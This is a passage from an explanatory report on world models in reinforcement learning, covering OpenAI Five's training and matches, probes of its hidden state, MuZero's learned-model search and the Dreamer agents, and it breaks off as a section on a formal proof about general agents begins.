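None of these steps predicts where a different action would lead, and OpenAI (2018) stated that Five used no search. The value is a prediction of one number, the reward to expect if play continues as usual. It doesn't depend on which action the agent is considering, so it isn't a world model as defined here. In LeCun's terms, Five always played in Mode-1 and never used Mode-2 in training.

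The one exception was the draft, when teams take turns picking heroes before the game. These picks matter a great deal because some heroes counter others. OpenAI's engineers added an output to the network that predicted the chance of winning. Five could play 17 heroes, which allow 4,900,896 match-ups between two teams of five, so the engineers recorded the predicted chance of winning at the start of a game for every match-up. A program then searched through the sequences of picks, assuming that the opponents would always make the best reply. This search was an internal simulation in which the engineers wrote the rules and the network's learned prediction scored the result.

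The predictions seem to have been of some use. OpenAI (2018) reported that in August 2018 a live audience deliberately picked a bad set of heroes for Five. Five's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before the game started, and it lost.

### Learning from 45,000 years of play

Five started with random parameters, and its heroes wandered aimlessly around the map. It learned by self-play, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against older versions so that it wouldn't forget how to beat them. The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method. Roughly, if the results of an action are better than the value estimated just before it, PPO makes that action a little more likely in similar situations, and if they are worse, a little less likely. PPO also limits how much each round of learning can change the policy.

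A move can matter ten minutes later, which makes learning difficult. Training multiplies future reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, and Berner and colleagues convert γ into a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the length of a step. With T = 0.133 seconds and γ at its highest setting, about 0.99984, the horizon is about 14 minutes. But each update traced errors back through the hidden state over only 16 steps, or about two seconds. The value estimate, a prediction of future reward, had to connect moves to later outcomes. If a position often leads to a won fight, its estimated value rises. Positions that often lead to it then gain value too, so credit for a victory gradually spreads to earlier positions.

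OpenAI Five succeeded through more training with an existing method, playing about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). OpenAI's engineers had expected to need a more advanced method, perhaps one that builds long plans out of shorter ones.

This fits LeCun's argument about efficiency well, since Five played for longer than recorded history to learn one game. It could also reuse very little of its experience. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might stop the system from ever playing competently. A model-based learner should be less wasteful, because a record of what an action led to stays accurate after the policy changes, as long as the rules stay the same. OpenAI could accept this inefficiency because a hero's death does no real harm and thousands of games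 can run at once.

### The matches

In August 2018, OpenAI Five played two games against top professionals at The International, Dota 2's world championship, and lost both after 45 minutes or more (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). OpenAI then gave it eight times as much training. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, with games lasting 38 and 21 minutes.

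OpenAI ran Arena to test whether unusual opponents could find a weakness that two games against one team might not expose. For four days, anyone on the internet could play against Five. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams accounted for its 42 losses. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games among Five's 7,215 wins because people often quit when they are losing and Five never does. Without those games, its record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a 99.0% win rate.

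Human teams lost the first 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. But one team won ten in a row, and ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* described how. Its players avoided group fights, where Five was strongest, and attacked buildings along a different lane. They killed Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the base. They escaped ambushes by using invisibility, which Five had never properly learned to handle. Then they bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed the Ancient before Five came back to defend it.

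The same trick could work ten times because OpenAI had frozen Five's parameters before Arena opened, so Five could not learn from the games. Between games, the human players shared what they had learned.

### Predictions in the hidden state

A system with no explicit model might still have an implicit one. Five's hidden state was a list of 4,096 numbers, none designed to represent anything in particular. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) looked for predictions in the hidden state using hidden-state decoders. A decoder is a kind of probe, a small separate network that takes the hidden state as input and learns to output one chosen fact, such as whether this hero will soon help destroy a certain tower.

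To train a probe, researchers normally need examples with the right answers attached. Here the answers lay in the future. OpenAI's system learned from slices of about 34 seconds while the games were still going on, so when a slice arrived nobody knew yet whether the tower would fall a minute later. Raiman and colleagues let the decoder's own later prediction stand in for the missing answer. The label at step *t* was

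y(t) = max(γ · y(t+1), x(t)),

where x(t) is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. If the tower falls within the slice, the label is 1 just before it falls and shrinks slightly with each step further back. If it doesn't fall within the slice, the label at the end of the slice is whatever the decoder predicts there, and the earlier labels shrink from that.

If the tower will fall in 60 seconds, or 450 steps, the correct label now is γ⁴⁵⁰, about 0.61. The slice ends after 34 seconds, 26 seconds before the fall. A well-trained decoder would output about 0.81 at that point, and discounting this over 256 steps gives 0.61. An untrained decoder would output nonsense, so most labels are wrong at first. But the slices in which a tower falls have correct labels, and from them the decoder learns to recognise the last half-minute before a fall. Its predictions there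 then provide good labels for the half-minute before that, and so on. Five learned to estimate value from the distant future in much the same way.

One drawback is that an output of 0.61 could mean either that the tower will certainly fall in a minute or that it has a 61% chance of falling immediately. Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as probabilities.

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. Decoders for the team's own targets worked best about 10,000 versions into training, while those for the enemy's targets kept improving up to version 56,000, the last one tested. The longer Five had trained, the earlier a decoder could predict an attack. They concluded that Five planned its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

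The matches against OG illustrate this. In the first game, the decoders predicted that Five would attack the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the decoders also predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In the second game they predicted an attack on a tower at the edge of the enemy base, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend it. Some predictions were wrong. One hero's decoder signalled a likely death, but the hero narrowly escaped.

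### Did the policy use them?

The policy doesn't necessarily use information just because it is readable. A doctor might tell from a pedestrian's pulse that a car has just come close, but the pedestrian doesn't check her pulse before crossing.

For most decoders, the engineers blocked the learning signal from passing back into Five's network, so the information the decoders found must have come from training on reward. (The win-probability output is a partial exception, since it passed a weak signal back.) Blocking the signal also meant that the decoders didn't affect how Five played, and their success doesn't show whether Five used the same information to choose its moves. To find out, the researchers would have had to alter the part of the hidden state that a decoder relied on and see whether the team then attacked a different tower. Raiman and colleagues report no such intervention.

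The decoder may also have done some of the predicting. The hidden state presumably held the heroes' positions and health, since Five needed these to play. From this information, a decoder with several layers could learn to predict that five healthy heroes marching on a weak tower will attack it. Comparing the decoder with an identical one trained on the raw observations would help test this, but Raiman and colleagues don't report that comparison either.

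These decoders also have a limit that better experiments on them wouldn't remove. They predicted what would happen given the way Five usually played. None took an action as an input, so none could predict what would happen if Five did something else. The predictions of the enemy's targets come a little closer to a world model because they concern other players, although in training those players were copies of Five.

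*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of stronger evidence from a much smaller game. It studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent was a recurrent network that had learned without a model, as Five had.

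Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were linear, meaning they could only take a weighted sum of the network's activity, so they could do little predicting of their own. They did far better than probes trained on the raw picture of the board, and the directions they predicted usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes improved, as they would if the agent were using the time to search.

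Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% when they made random changes of the same size. Steering the route of a box was harder, succeeding in 56 to 81% of cases, but it still worked much more often than random changes did.

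This is good evidence that model-free training can produce an agent that plans internally, which makes it more plausible that Five did so but doesn't establish it. Sokoban is a small game with no hidden information or chance, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment can learn to plan. They require that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The Dota decoders are relevant mainly to the first requirement.

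### Plans without planning

Richard Ngo (2018), an AI researcher, offered a different reading in *Thoughts on Esport AIs*, before Five had played any professionals. He distinguished having plans from planning. Five could carry out complex strategies, including one that human professionals had only recently adopted, but in his view the training process did the planning and Five merely followed the result. He compared this to Daniel Dennett's view of animals, which behave competently without understanding why because evolution produced their behavior. He also suspected that Dota might be easier than people thought, and that a player with superb control of its hero might need only a few dozen good responses to common patterns, with no deep strategic thought.

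Ngo therefore predicted that even if Five beat professionals, someone would find a strange strategy to defeat it once the public could play it. Arena only barely confirmed this. One team found a method that worked repeatedly, but it took skill to carry out, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots.

Five's failure to protect its Ancient also fits Ngo's reading. An agent that could work out consequences might have predicted that the building was about to fall, even if its opponents in self-play had never attacked that way. But a world model learned from the same self-play might have failed too, because its training data would have included few such attacks.

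OpenAI's team was cautious about saying how much Five planned. When the team answered questions on Reddit during Arena, a player complained that Five reacted to what it saw and didn't seem to suspect an ambush when the enemy disappeared from view. Susan Zhang replied that Five had learned to counter strategies that came up in its own training, and that its way of approaching a win might not match how people think about strategy. Jonathan Raiman, answering a similar question, said that long-term planning is hard to separate from other skills when measuring play.

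Five is evidence that an agent can play one game extremely well without a separate predictive part and without simulating when it decides. Whether Five had an implicit model remains open. The formal proof that general agents contain a world model doesn't settle this, because it concerns agents that can reach many different goals and Five had only one.

### How narrow the game was

Dota 2 is a single setting, and OpenAI Five played a restricted version of it. OpenAI removed the items that let one player control several characters at once and limited Five to 17 of the game's 117 heroes. When a team member said in the Reddit session that there was little more to gain from competition, a player objected that 17 heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, while 117 make about 168 million.

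Five received positions, health and the time left on each ability as exact numbers instead of screen images. It got these for everything in view at once, while a human player has to move the camera and click through menus. Berner and colleagues say they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and that drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. They don't think the difference biased the comparison with human players much. But Five didn't have to deal with much of what a robot or a pedestrian finds hard, such as telling where one object ends and another begins.

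Hand-written rules chose which items to buy, which abilities to improve, and which items a hero kept ready for use. They also controlled the courier that delivers purchases. Berner and colleagues believe that Five would eventually have played better without these rules. But the rules did spare it from learning parts of the game, and Brockman later called the scripted components a weakness that further training wouldn't fix.

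The reward also contained human knowledge. Winning earned 5 points, but OpenAI also gave points for gaining gold, damaging towers and staying healthy, and deducted points for dying. In a small experiment with reward only for winning or losing, the system learned far more slowly but still became good enough to beat a hand-written bot consistently, which Berner and colleagues found surprising. It reached 155 on their rating scale, where random play scores 0 and the hand-written bot about 100. The version that beat OG scored 254. The result mildly supports Silver and colleagues' expectation that a simple reward would be enough in the long run, but OpenAI didn't test the win-or-lose reward at full scale.

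### What carried over

OpenAI Five trained almost entirely without human data, yet it beat humans, who play differently from its training opponents. This modest form of transfer required deliberate changes to training. OpenAI's first agent, a bot for one-against-one games, beat other bots in March 2017 but played poorly against people. It began to beat humans after the engineers randomised the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training. Five used the same method, a form of domain randomisation, and also trained with random teams of heroes and varied items.

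Over the ten months, the game's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI kept adding actions and observations. Training from scratch after each change would have taken too long, so the engineers developed a method they called "surgery". To give the network a new input, such as the time until certain creeps appear, they added connections for it and set their strength to zero. At first the altered network behaved exactly like the old one, and training then strengthened whichever connections proved useful. When they let the network control a new action, they introduced it in a small share of the training games and raised the share gradually, because a sudden change could make the system relearn large parts of its strategy.

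OpenAI performed more than twenty such surgeries, including one that moved Five to a new version of Dota eight days before the match with OG. Surgery preserves a skill so that training can continue, which is a lesser achievement than coping with new rules unaided. In the Reddit session, David Farhi of OpenAI said Five wasn't kept open to the public mainly because its understanding would fall a little further behind with each patch.

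Berner and colleagues also checked whether surgery had drawbacks. After the OG match they trained a second system, Rerun, from random parameters on the final version of the game, with none of the changes along the way. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for Five, and Rerun beat the final version of Five in more than 98% of games. It did better partly because it began with settings that the engineers had spent ten months discovering. But they also report that Five, which had gone through surgery, levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, so reusing earlier learning saved a great deal of time but apparently limited Five's later progress.

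Transfer between heroes was mixed too. In early training, a run with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17, which suggests that much of the skill is common to all of them. Bringing new heroes up to the top level was harder. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, Five played the new ones better than about 95% of human players, but it was improving too slowly to reach professional standard with them before the OG match. OpenAI hadn't established why, but its guesses included a network that was too small and too little time for the new heroes to catch up with those Five had already mastered.

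The most surprising transfer was to human teammates. In training, copies of one network controlled all five heroes. OpenAI expected that playing with people would need special training, but when people took over some of the heroes, the remaining copies played along reasonably well. Sheever, a Dota commentator who tried it, said that her computer teammate had given its life for her. People played 35,466 games in this mode during Arena, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The quality of the cooperation is hard to judge. Zhang said during Arena that the team hadn't fully studied it, and a policy could help a human teammate just by treating her as another copy of itself.

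None of OpenAI Five's skill transferred beyond Dota. OpenAI reused Rapid, the software that trained Five, to teach a robot hand to turn a block, but the hand learned from scratch in its own simulator. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided that researchers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once. Crossing a road is not such a contest, since the pedestrian and the driver both want to avoid a collision. Training an agent this way to cross a road would also require a simulator in which drivers behave like real ones.

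## MuZero and Dreamer: agents built to plan or practise inside a learned model

Unlike OpenAI Five, Google DeepMind's MuZero and Dreamer each have a dedicated model for predicting the game, which they learn from experience. MuZero runs its model forward before every move to see where its options lead. Dreamer runs its model forward during training to generate imagined practice, then acts without looking ahead.

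Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, call planning with a model while acting "decision-time planning" and practising inside one during training "background planning". Decision-time planning tends to adapt quickly to new situations. Background planning tends to reduce the data needed for training, but the trained agent can be as brittle in unfamiliar situations as one that learned without a model.

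### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search consults the rules of the game to find out where a move leads, which moves are legal and whether the game is over. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the search and replaced them with a neural network made of three functions:

- The representation function turns what the agent has observed (board positions or screen images) into a hidden state.
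- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and gives a policy (a probability for each move) and a value.

At each turn MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations:

1. The representation function encodes the current position, which becomes the root of the tree.
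2. From the root, the program follows moves already in the tree, always taking the one with the highest score, until it reaches a move it hasn't tried.
3. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the hidden state that follow this move, and the prediction function estimates the value there.
4. The program adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.
5. After 800 such passes in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero plays a move, favouring those that the search followed most often.

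The score of a move *a* in hidden state *s* is

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, N is the number of passes that have continued from *s*, n(a) is the number of those that took *a*, and c is about 1.25. Suppose N is 50. Move A has an average of 0.6, a probability of 0.2 and 30 of the passes, so it scores 0.66. Move B has a lower average of 0.5, but it has a probability of 0.5 and 5 passes, so it scores 1.24 and the search tries it next. As more passes take B, its second term shrinks, and B needs a good average to stay ahead.

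To train MuZero, the program takes a stretch of a game MuZero has played, encodes the first position and runs the dynamics function five steps forward using the moves that were played. At each step it compares the predictions with the reward that followed, the later result, and how often the search chose each move. Training reduces the sum of these errors, none of which measures whether the hidden state could reproduce the board or the screen.

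The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a value-equivalent model because it only has to get rewards, values and good moves right. A pedestrian with such a model could ignore a car's colour but not its speed. The model meets this report's definition of a world model because its predictions depend on the action, but it covers only the parts of the future that affect the score.

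MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Atari games, model-free agents had been ahead of model-based ones, but MuZero beat the best model-free agent, R2D2, in 42 of 57 games. It used 20 billion frames of play, compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion.

A version called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search on old games with the latest network to get new training targets from old data. With 200 million frames per game, or roughly 39 days of play, its median score was 731% on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. The best model-free agent with the same amount of data reached 431%. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had gained little from reusing its experience.

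These agents differed in many ways besides whether they had a model. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a closer comparison in Ms. Pacman. They kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard model-free method. The altered agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score.

### Why long rollouts go wrong

Mistakes accumulate along a rollout. If each predicted step is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* steps are right is 0.99ⁿ. That is 95% for 5 steps, 86% for 15 and 37% for 100, and a half-hour game of Minecraft has 36,000 steps.

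The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because after a mistake the model has to continue from a state that may be unlike anything in its training. But it also counts many mistakes that make no difference to what the agent should do, such as the wrong shade of grass.

The usual remedy is to stop early and estimate the rest. An agent predicts the rewards for *k* steps and then adds the value of the state it has reached, so its estimate of the total is

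r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k v(s_k).

As in OpenAI Five's training, γ discounts later rewards. The value *v* is learned from how things turned out from similar states, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the distant future step by step. A pedestrian can imagine the next four seconds and know from experience that a traffic island is a good place to end up.

Much then depends on the value estimate, which can be badly wrong in positions the agent rarely reaches. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with one that tried every move in turn, including those the policy thought very unlikely. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, trying every move and picking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy. Even a perfect world model therefore doesn't guarantee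 good planning if the agent misjudges the states the model predicts.

### What MuZero's model gets right

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's learned model predicts rewards correctly. The researchers trained dozens of MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. For many sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the game gave.

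The model's predictions were almost perfect over very short sequences, but the error grew with length, even within the five or ten steps used in training and even for the agent's own way of playing. The error was also larger for sequences that the agent was less likely to play. This is a problem for planning, which is supposed to find something better than what the agent already does. In two of the three tasks, a model from early in training gave very inaccurate estimates for the better policy that the agent later learned.

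He and colleagues then let the search explore freely by removing the learned policy that normally guides it and replacing the learned values with random play inside the model. With the pole, this worked to some extent, though far worse than the same search using the true rules. With the spacecraft and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone with the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout. They concluded that, besides saving time, the policy keeps the search among moves for which the model is accurate.

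They also speculated that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, rather than by supporting planning. The results on their three tasks suggest this, but MuZero's results in Go do not. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained program up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, it still played as well as AlphaZero did using the game's actual rules.

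Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, show how much the quality of the model varies from game to game. They trained MuZero on small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. The decoder changed playing strength only slightly, but its errors helped to train the rest of the network, which was not true of the OpenAI Five decoders. An ordinary MuZero's hidden states might therefore decode into worse pictures.

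In the two board games, the decoded boards matched the real game through long sequences, with some mistakes and blurring. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close to the real ones for only about five steps, the length of the training sequences. The decoder did worst on small moving objects. It couldn't recover the ball in Breakout, even from a hidden state that MuZero had just computed from the real screen.

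MuZero's search included some impossible continuations. In one Gomoku search, it placed a stone on an occupied point. In another branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, but this had no effect on the predicted value, which still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues found that values generally stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. MuZero didn't need an accurate picture of the board there because it only had to predict the winner.

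Averaging also protects the search from errors in the value estimates. In Go, some estimates were too high and others too low, so their average along a path was more accurate than the individual estimates. This protection has limits, since play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search ran to thousands of passes.

### How much the search adds

During training, MuZero's search chooses moves and provides the targets that the policy learns to imitate. After training, it only chooses moves. To find out which of these uses of search matters most, Hamrick and colleagues turned them on separately in eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, simulated robots and small-board Go. On their scale, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the full MuZero.

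| What the full search did | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent looked only one step ahead to compute its targets) | 46.7 |
| Provided targets for the policy | 68.5 |
| Chose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and chose moves after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Search after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. In a separate test that left out Go, search after training added 7.4 percentage points, and raising it from the usual setting to 625 passes per move made the median result slightly worse. Deep search was rarely important during training either. Looking two steps ahead produced a reasonable policy even in Sokoban and Go.

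Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that a trained MuZero plays Atari games well when it follows its policy without searching. LeCun's Mode-1 also acts from a policy without planning. But Atari games and most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks test the agent in situations it trained on, where a good policy should be enough. Decision-time planning ought to matter more for performance in new situations, which these scores don't measure.

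### Dreamer: practice in imagination

Unlike MuZero, Dreamer does not use search. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, DreamerV3, which consists of a world model, an "actor" that chooses actions (the policy) and a "critic" that estimates value.

The world model starts by compressing each observation *x_t*, such as a screen image, into a short code *z_t*. A recurrent network, like the one in OpenAI Five, keeps a running summary *h_t* of what has happened. It updates the summary from the previous summary, code and action:

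h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1)).

The model predicts the next code from *h_t* alone, without the new image. Training brings this prediction closer to the code that the encoder computes from the real image. It also teaches the model to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the image from *h_t* and *z_t*. The reconstruction forces the code to keep information about the scene, which MuZero's training does not require.

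The actor practises entirely in these codes, so the model doesn't have to produce any pictures. Each imagined episode starts from a moment recorded in real play. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for 16 steps. The critic then estimates the reward that would follow. If a sequence turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to choose those actions. Meanwhile, the actor keeps playing the real game, which gives the model new recordings to learn from.

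Because every rollout is short and starts from a real moment, errors can build up over only 16 steps. Hafner and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.997 per step. If the reward were the same at every step, the 16 imagined steps would make up about 5% of the discounted total (1 − 0.997¹⁶), and the other 95% would come from later steps, which Dreamer relies on the critic to estimate. The world model predicts what an action leads to over the next few steps, which lets the actor try out actions that it didn't take in real play.

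When Dreamer acts, it encodes what it sees and uses its world model to update a summary of the present, from which the actor chooses an action. It does no rollout, so it does not use the part of the model that predicts the future. Dreamer therefore shows that an agent does not have to simulate the future when it makes a decision, at least for the tasks it has mastered.

### One set of settings, 150 tasks

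Experts usually have to readjust a reinforcement learning algorithm for each new kind of task. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 did substantially better in every group of tasks than PPO, the model-free method behind OpenAI Five, when PPO's settings were also fixed. It also beat MuZero in Atari games with a fraction of the computing power.

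On a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks, DreamerV3 performed better after 100 million frames than two model-free agents, IMPALA and R2D2+, did after a billion. Hafner and colleagues point out that those two agents were not designed to learn from less data, so the tenfold difference overstates the advantage of having a model.

Dreamer wasn't the best at everything. When agents could play each Atari game for only two hours, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that searches as it plays, held the record. Hafner and colleagues consider the comparison difficult because EfficientZero restarted levels early to get more varied data.

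DreamerV3's best-known result is in Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect or make a series of 12 items, such as an iron pickaxe, each of which depends on earlier ones. The agent is rewarded only for these items, and every episode takes place in a new world. Earlier agents had needed recordings of human players or training tasks that gradually became harder. DreamerV3 learned from scratch, and every copy the researchers trained found a diamond within 100 million steps. None of the other algorithms they ran, including PPO, did so.

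At 20 steps per second, 100 million steps is about 58 days of game time, though Dreamer's training took only nine days on one graphics processor (GPU). OpenAI's earlier agent VPT, which learned from human play and then by reinforcement learning, used 720 GPUs for nine days. An expert human finds a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, according to Scientific American (2025). The expert has played before, but the gap is large enough to show that a world model alone doesn't make an agent learn as fast as a person.

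*TransDreamerV3* (2025), which proposes a modified version of DreamerV3, adds that the original solves the diamond task only occasionally. That is compatible with the original claim that every trained agent found at least one diamond, because an agent could do this and still fail in most of its games. Hafner and colleagues also used a setting from earlier work that made blocks easier to break, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random has trouble holding down a key.

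To find out which signals taught DreamerV3 its codes, Hafner and colleagues blocked different sources of learning on 14 tasks. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and much less on learning to predict reward and value. This supports LeCun in his disagreement with Silver and colleagues, since he argued that observations carry far more information than rewards. But MuZero is a counterexample to any strong version of his view, because it reached superhuman level at Go with a model that learned only from rewards, values and moves.

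### Strong agents with weak models

Reconstructing images doesn't guarantee an accurate model either. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and four other agents that alternate between real play and practice inside a learned model. In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the final score ranges from −21 (losing every point) to 21.

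Lu and colleagues then discarded each agent's policy, froze its finished world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's original method. If the model were a good copy of Pong, the new policy should have played the real game about as well as the old one.

| Agent | Score of original policy | Score of new policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
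| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The models also made errors when an independent policy, trained on the real game, played inside them. The ball disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, and one model failed to respond properly to the player's actions. Each agent was trained only once, so the exact scores could change in another run. But the effect extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the agents on 26 Atari games, and for each agent the new policy did worse in at least 22 games.

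Lu and colleagues suggest that a bad model can still train a good player because it mostly produces variations on the agent's recent real experience. If the policy starts to exploit a mistake in the model, the next round of real play exposes the mistake and the model's training corrects it.

They tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. Two agents got worse and a third was slightly affected, but one did not get worse and the last showed no clear pattern. Continual correction is probably only part of the explanation.

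In Pong, the ball covers only a few pixels, so a model that gets everything else right has a low reconstruction error but is useless for playing the game. Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the region of the ball. In four of the five designs, this raised the scores of new policies by about 6 to 12 points compared with matched models without the penalty, though none came close to 21. Unlike reconstruction, which gives weight to whatever fills the screen, MuZero's training gives weight to whatever affects the score.

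### Diamonds from recordings, and robots

Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), shows that an agent can learn a useful policy without this correction from real play. Its world model learned Minecraft from recordings, mostly videos with no record of which keys the player pressed, and needed only a small amount of data with actions to learn what the keys do. The policy then practised inside the model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds without interacting with the game during training.

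*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that Dreamer 4 did substantially better than a version of VPT that also learned only from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. Dreamer 4 also beat agents trained to copy the recorded actions, which suggests that practising inside the learned model improved its policy.

Dreamer 4 succeeded where Lu and colleagues' results with frozen models might have suggested it would fail. Its world model has about two billion parameters, while theirs ranged from roughly 10 million to 220 million, and the recordings and training methods also differed. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters. Bigger models trained on more varied data may be accurate in more of the situations a policy reaches.

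Learning with little or no live practice is most valuable for robots, which are slow, can break and can't run in thousands of copies at once. Philipp Wu and colleagues applied Dreamer's approach to physical robots in *DayDreamer* (2022). *DreamerNav* uses world models to steer a robot around people and obstacles indoors, and reports that real-world deployments validated the models' ability to generalise. A model that learns from a robot's own sensors avoids a programmer's mistakes about friction or motor strength, but it makes other mistakes, and the robot has to keep acting in the real world to find them.

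### What a learned model buys

The clearest benefit of a model is that the agent learns more from the same experience, but training and running the model takes extra computation. That is worthwhile for a robot, which must gather experience in real time, but not for a game that runs thousands of times faster. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that in some tasks an agent may not need a model at all to reach strong final performance.

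DreamerV3 can learn a maze or a robot arm with the same settings, but the agent that learned the maze has learned nothing about the arm. Hamrick and colleagues ran a more demanding test, of whether a model helps an agent in situations it hasn't trained for, and the results were discouraging. They trained MuZero on a simplified Pac-Man with 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested it on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and after about 125 passes per move it began to hurt performance. Searching with the real game helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but these agents still did far worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

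So even a perfect model gave only limited transfer when the policy and the values didn't transfer. Hamrick and colleagues add that if the policy and values do transfer, it isn't clear why the agent needs a model. One reply is that their agents had the same goal in every maze. Values are specific to a goal, but a prediction of where a ghost will move is useful whether the player wants to avoid it or catch it.

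MuZero's kind of model has less of this advantage. Nothing in its training makes it keep information that doesn't affect the score, so what it learned might be of little use to someone who wanted it to lose at Go as quickly as possible or make a pretty pattern with the stones. A model can be wrong about almost everything and still serve a single goal, but it has to be right about more of the world with each goal that is added.

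## A proof that general agents contain a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied agents that can reach many goals in one environment. They proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its first moves can work out, to a known accuracy, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent learned or how it works internally, so it covers agents that learned entirely from reward. The researchers contrast their result with Brooks's view that intelligence does not need a model.

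### Agents, goals and failure rates

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a), and this probability never changes. The agent always sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limit on its error.

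The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the history and a goal. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain these together in a fixed order, and some can be met by completing any one of several chains. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

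Even the best course of action can fail through bad luck, so the theorem compares the agent with the best possible agent. A failure rate δ of 0.1 means that, for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 90% of the highest possible chance. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 60% of the time, this robot must do so at least 54% of the time.

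### Reading a probability from a choice

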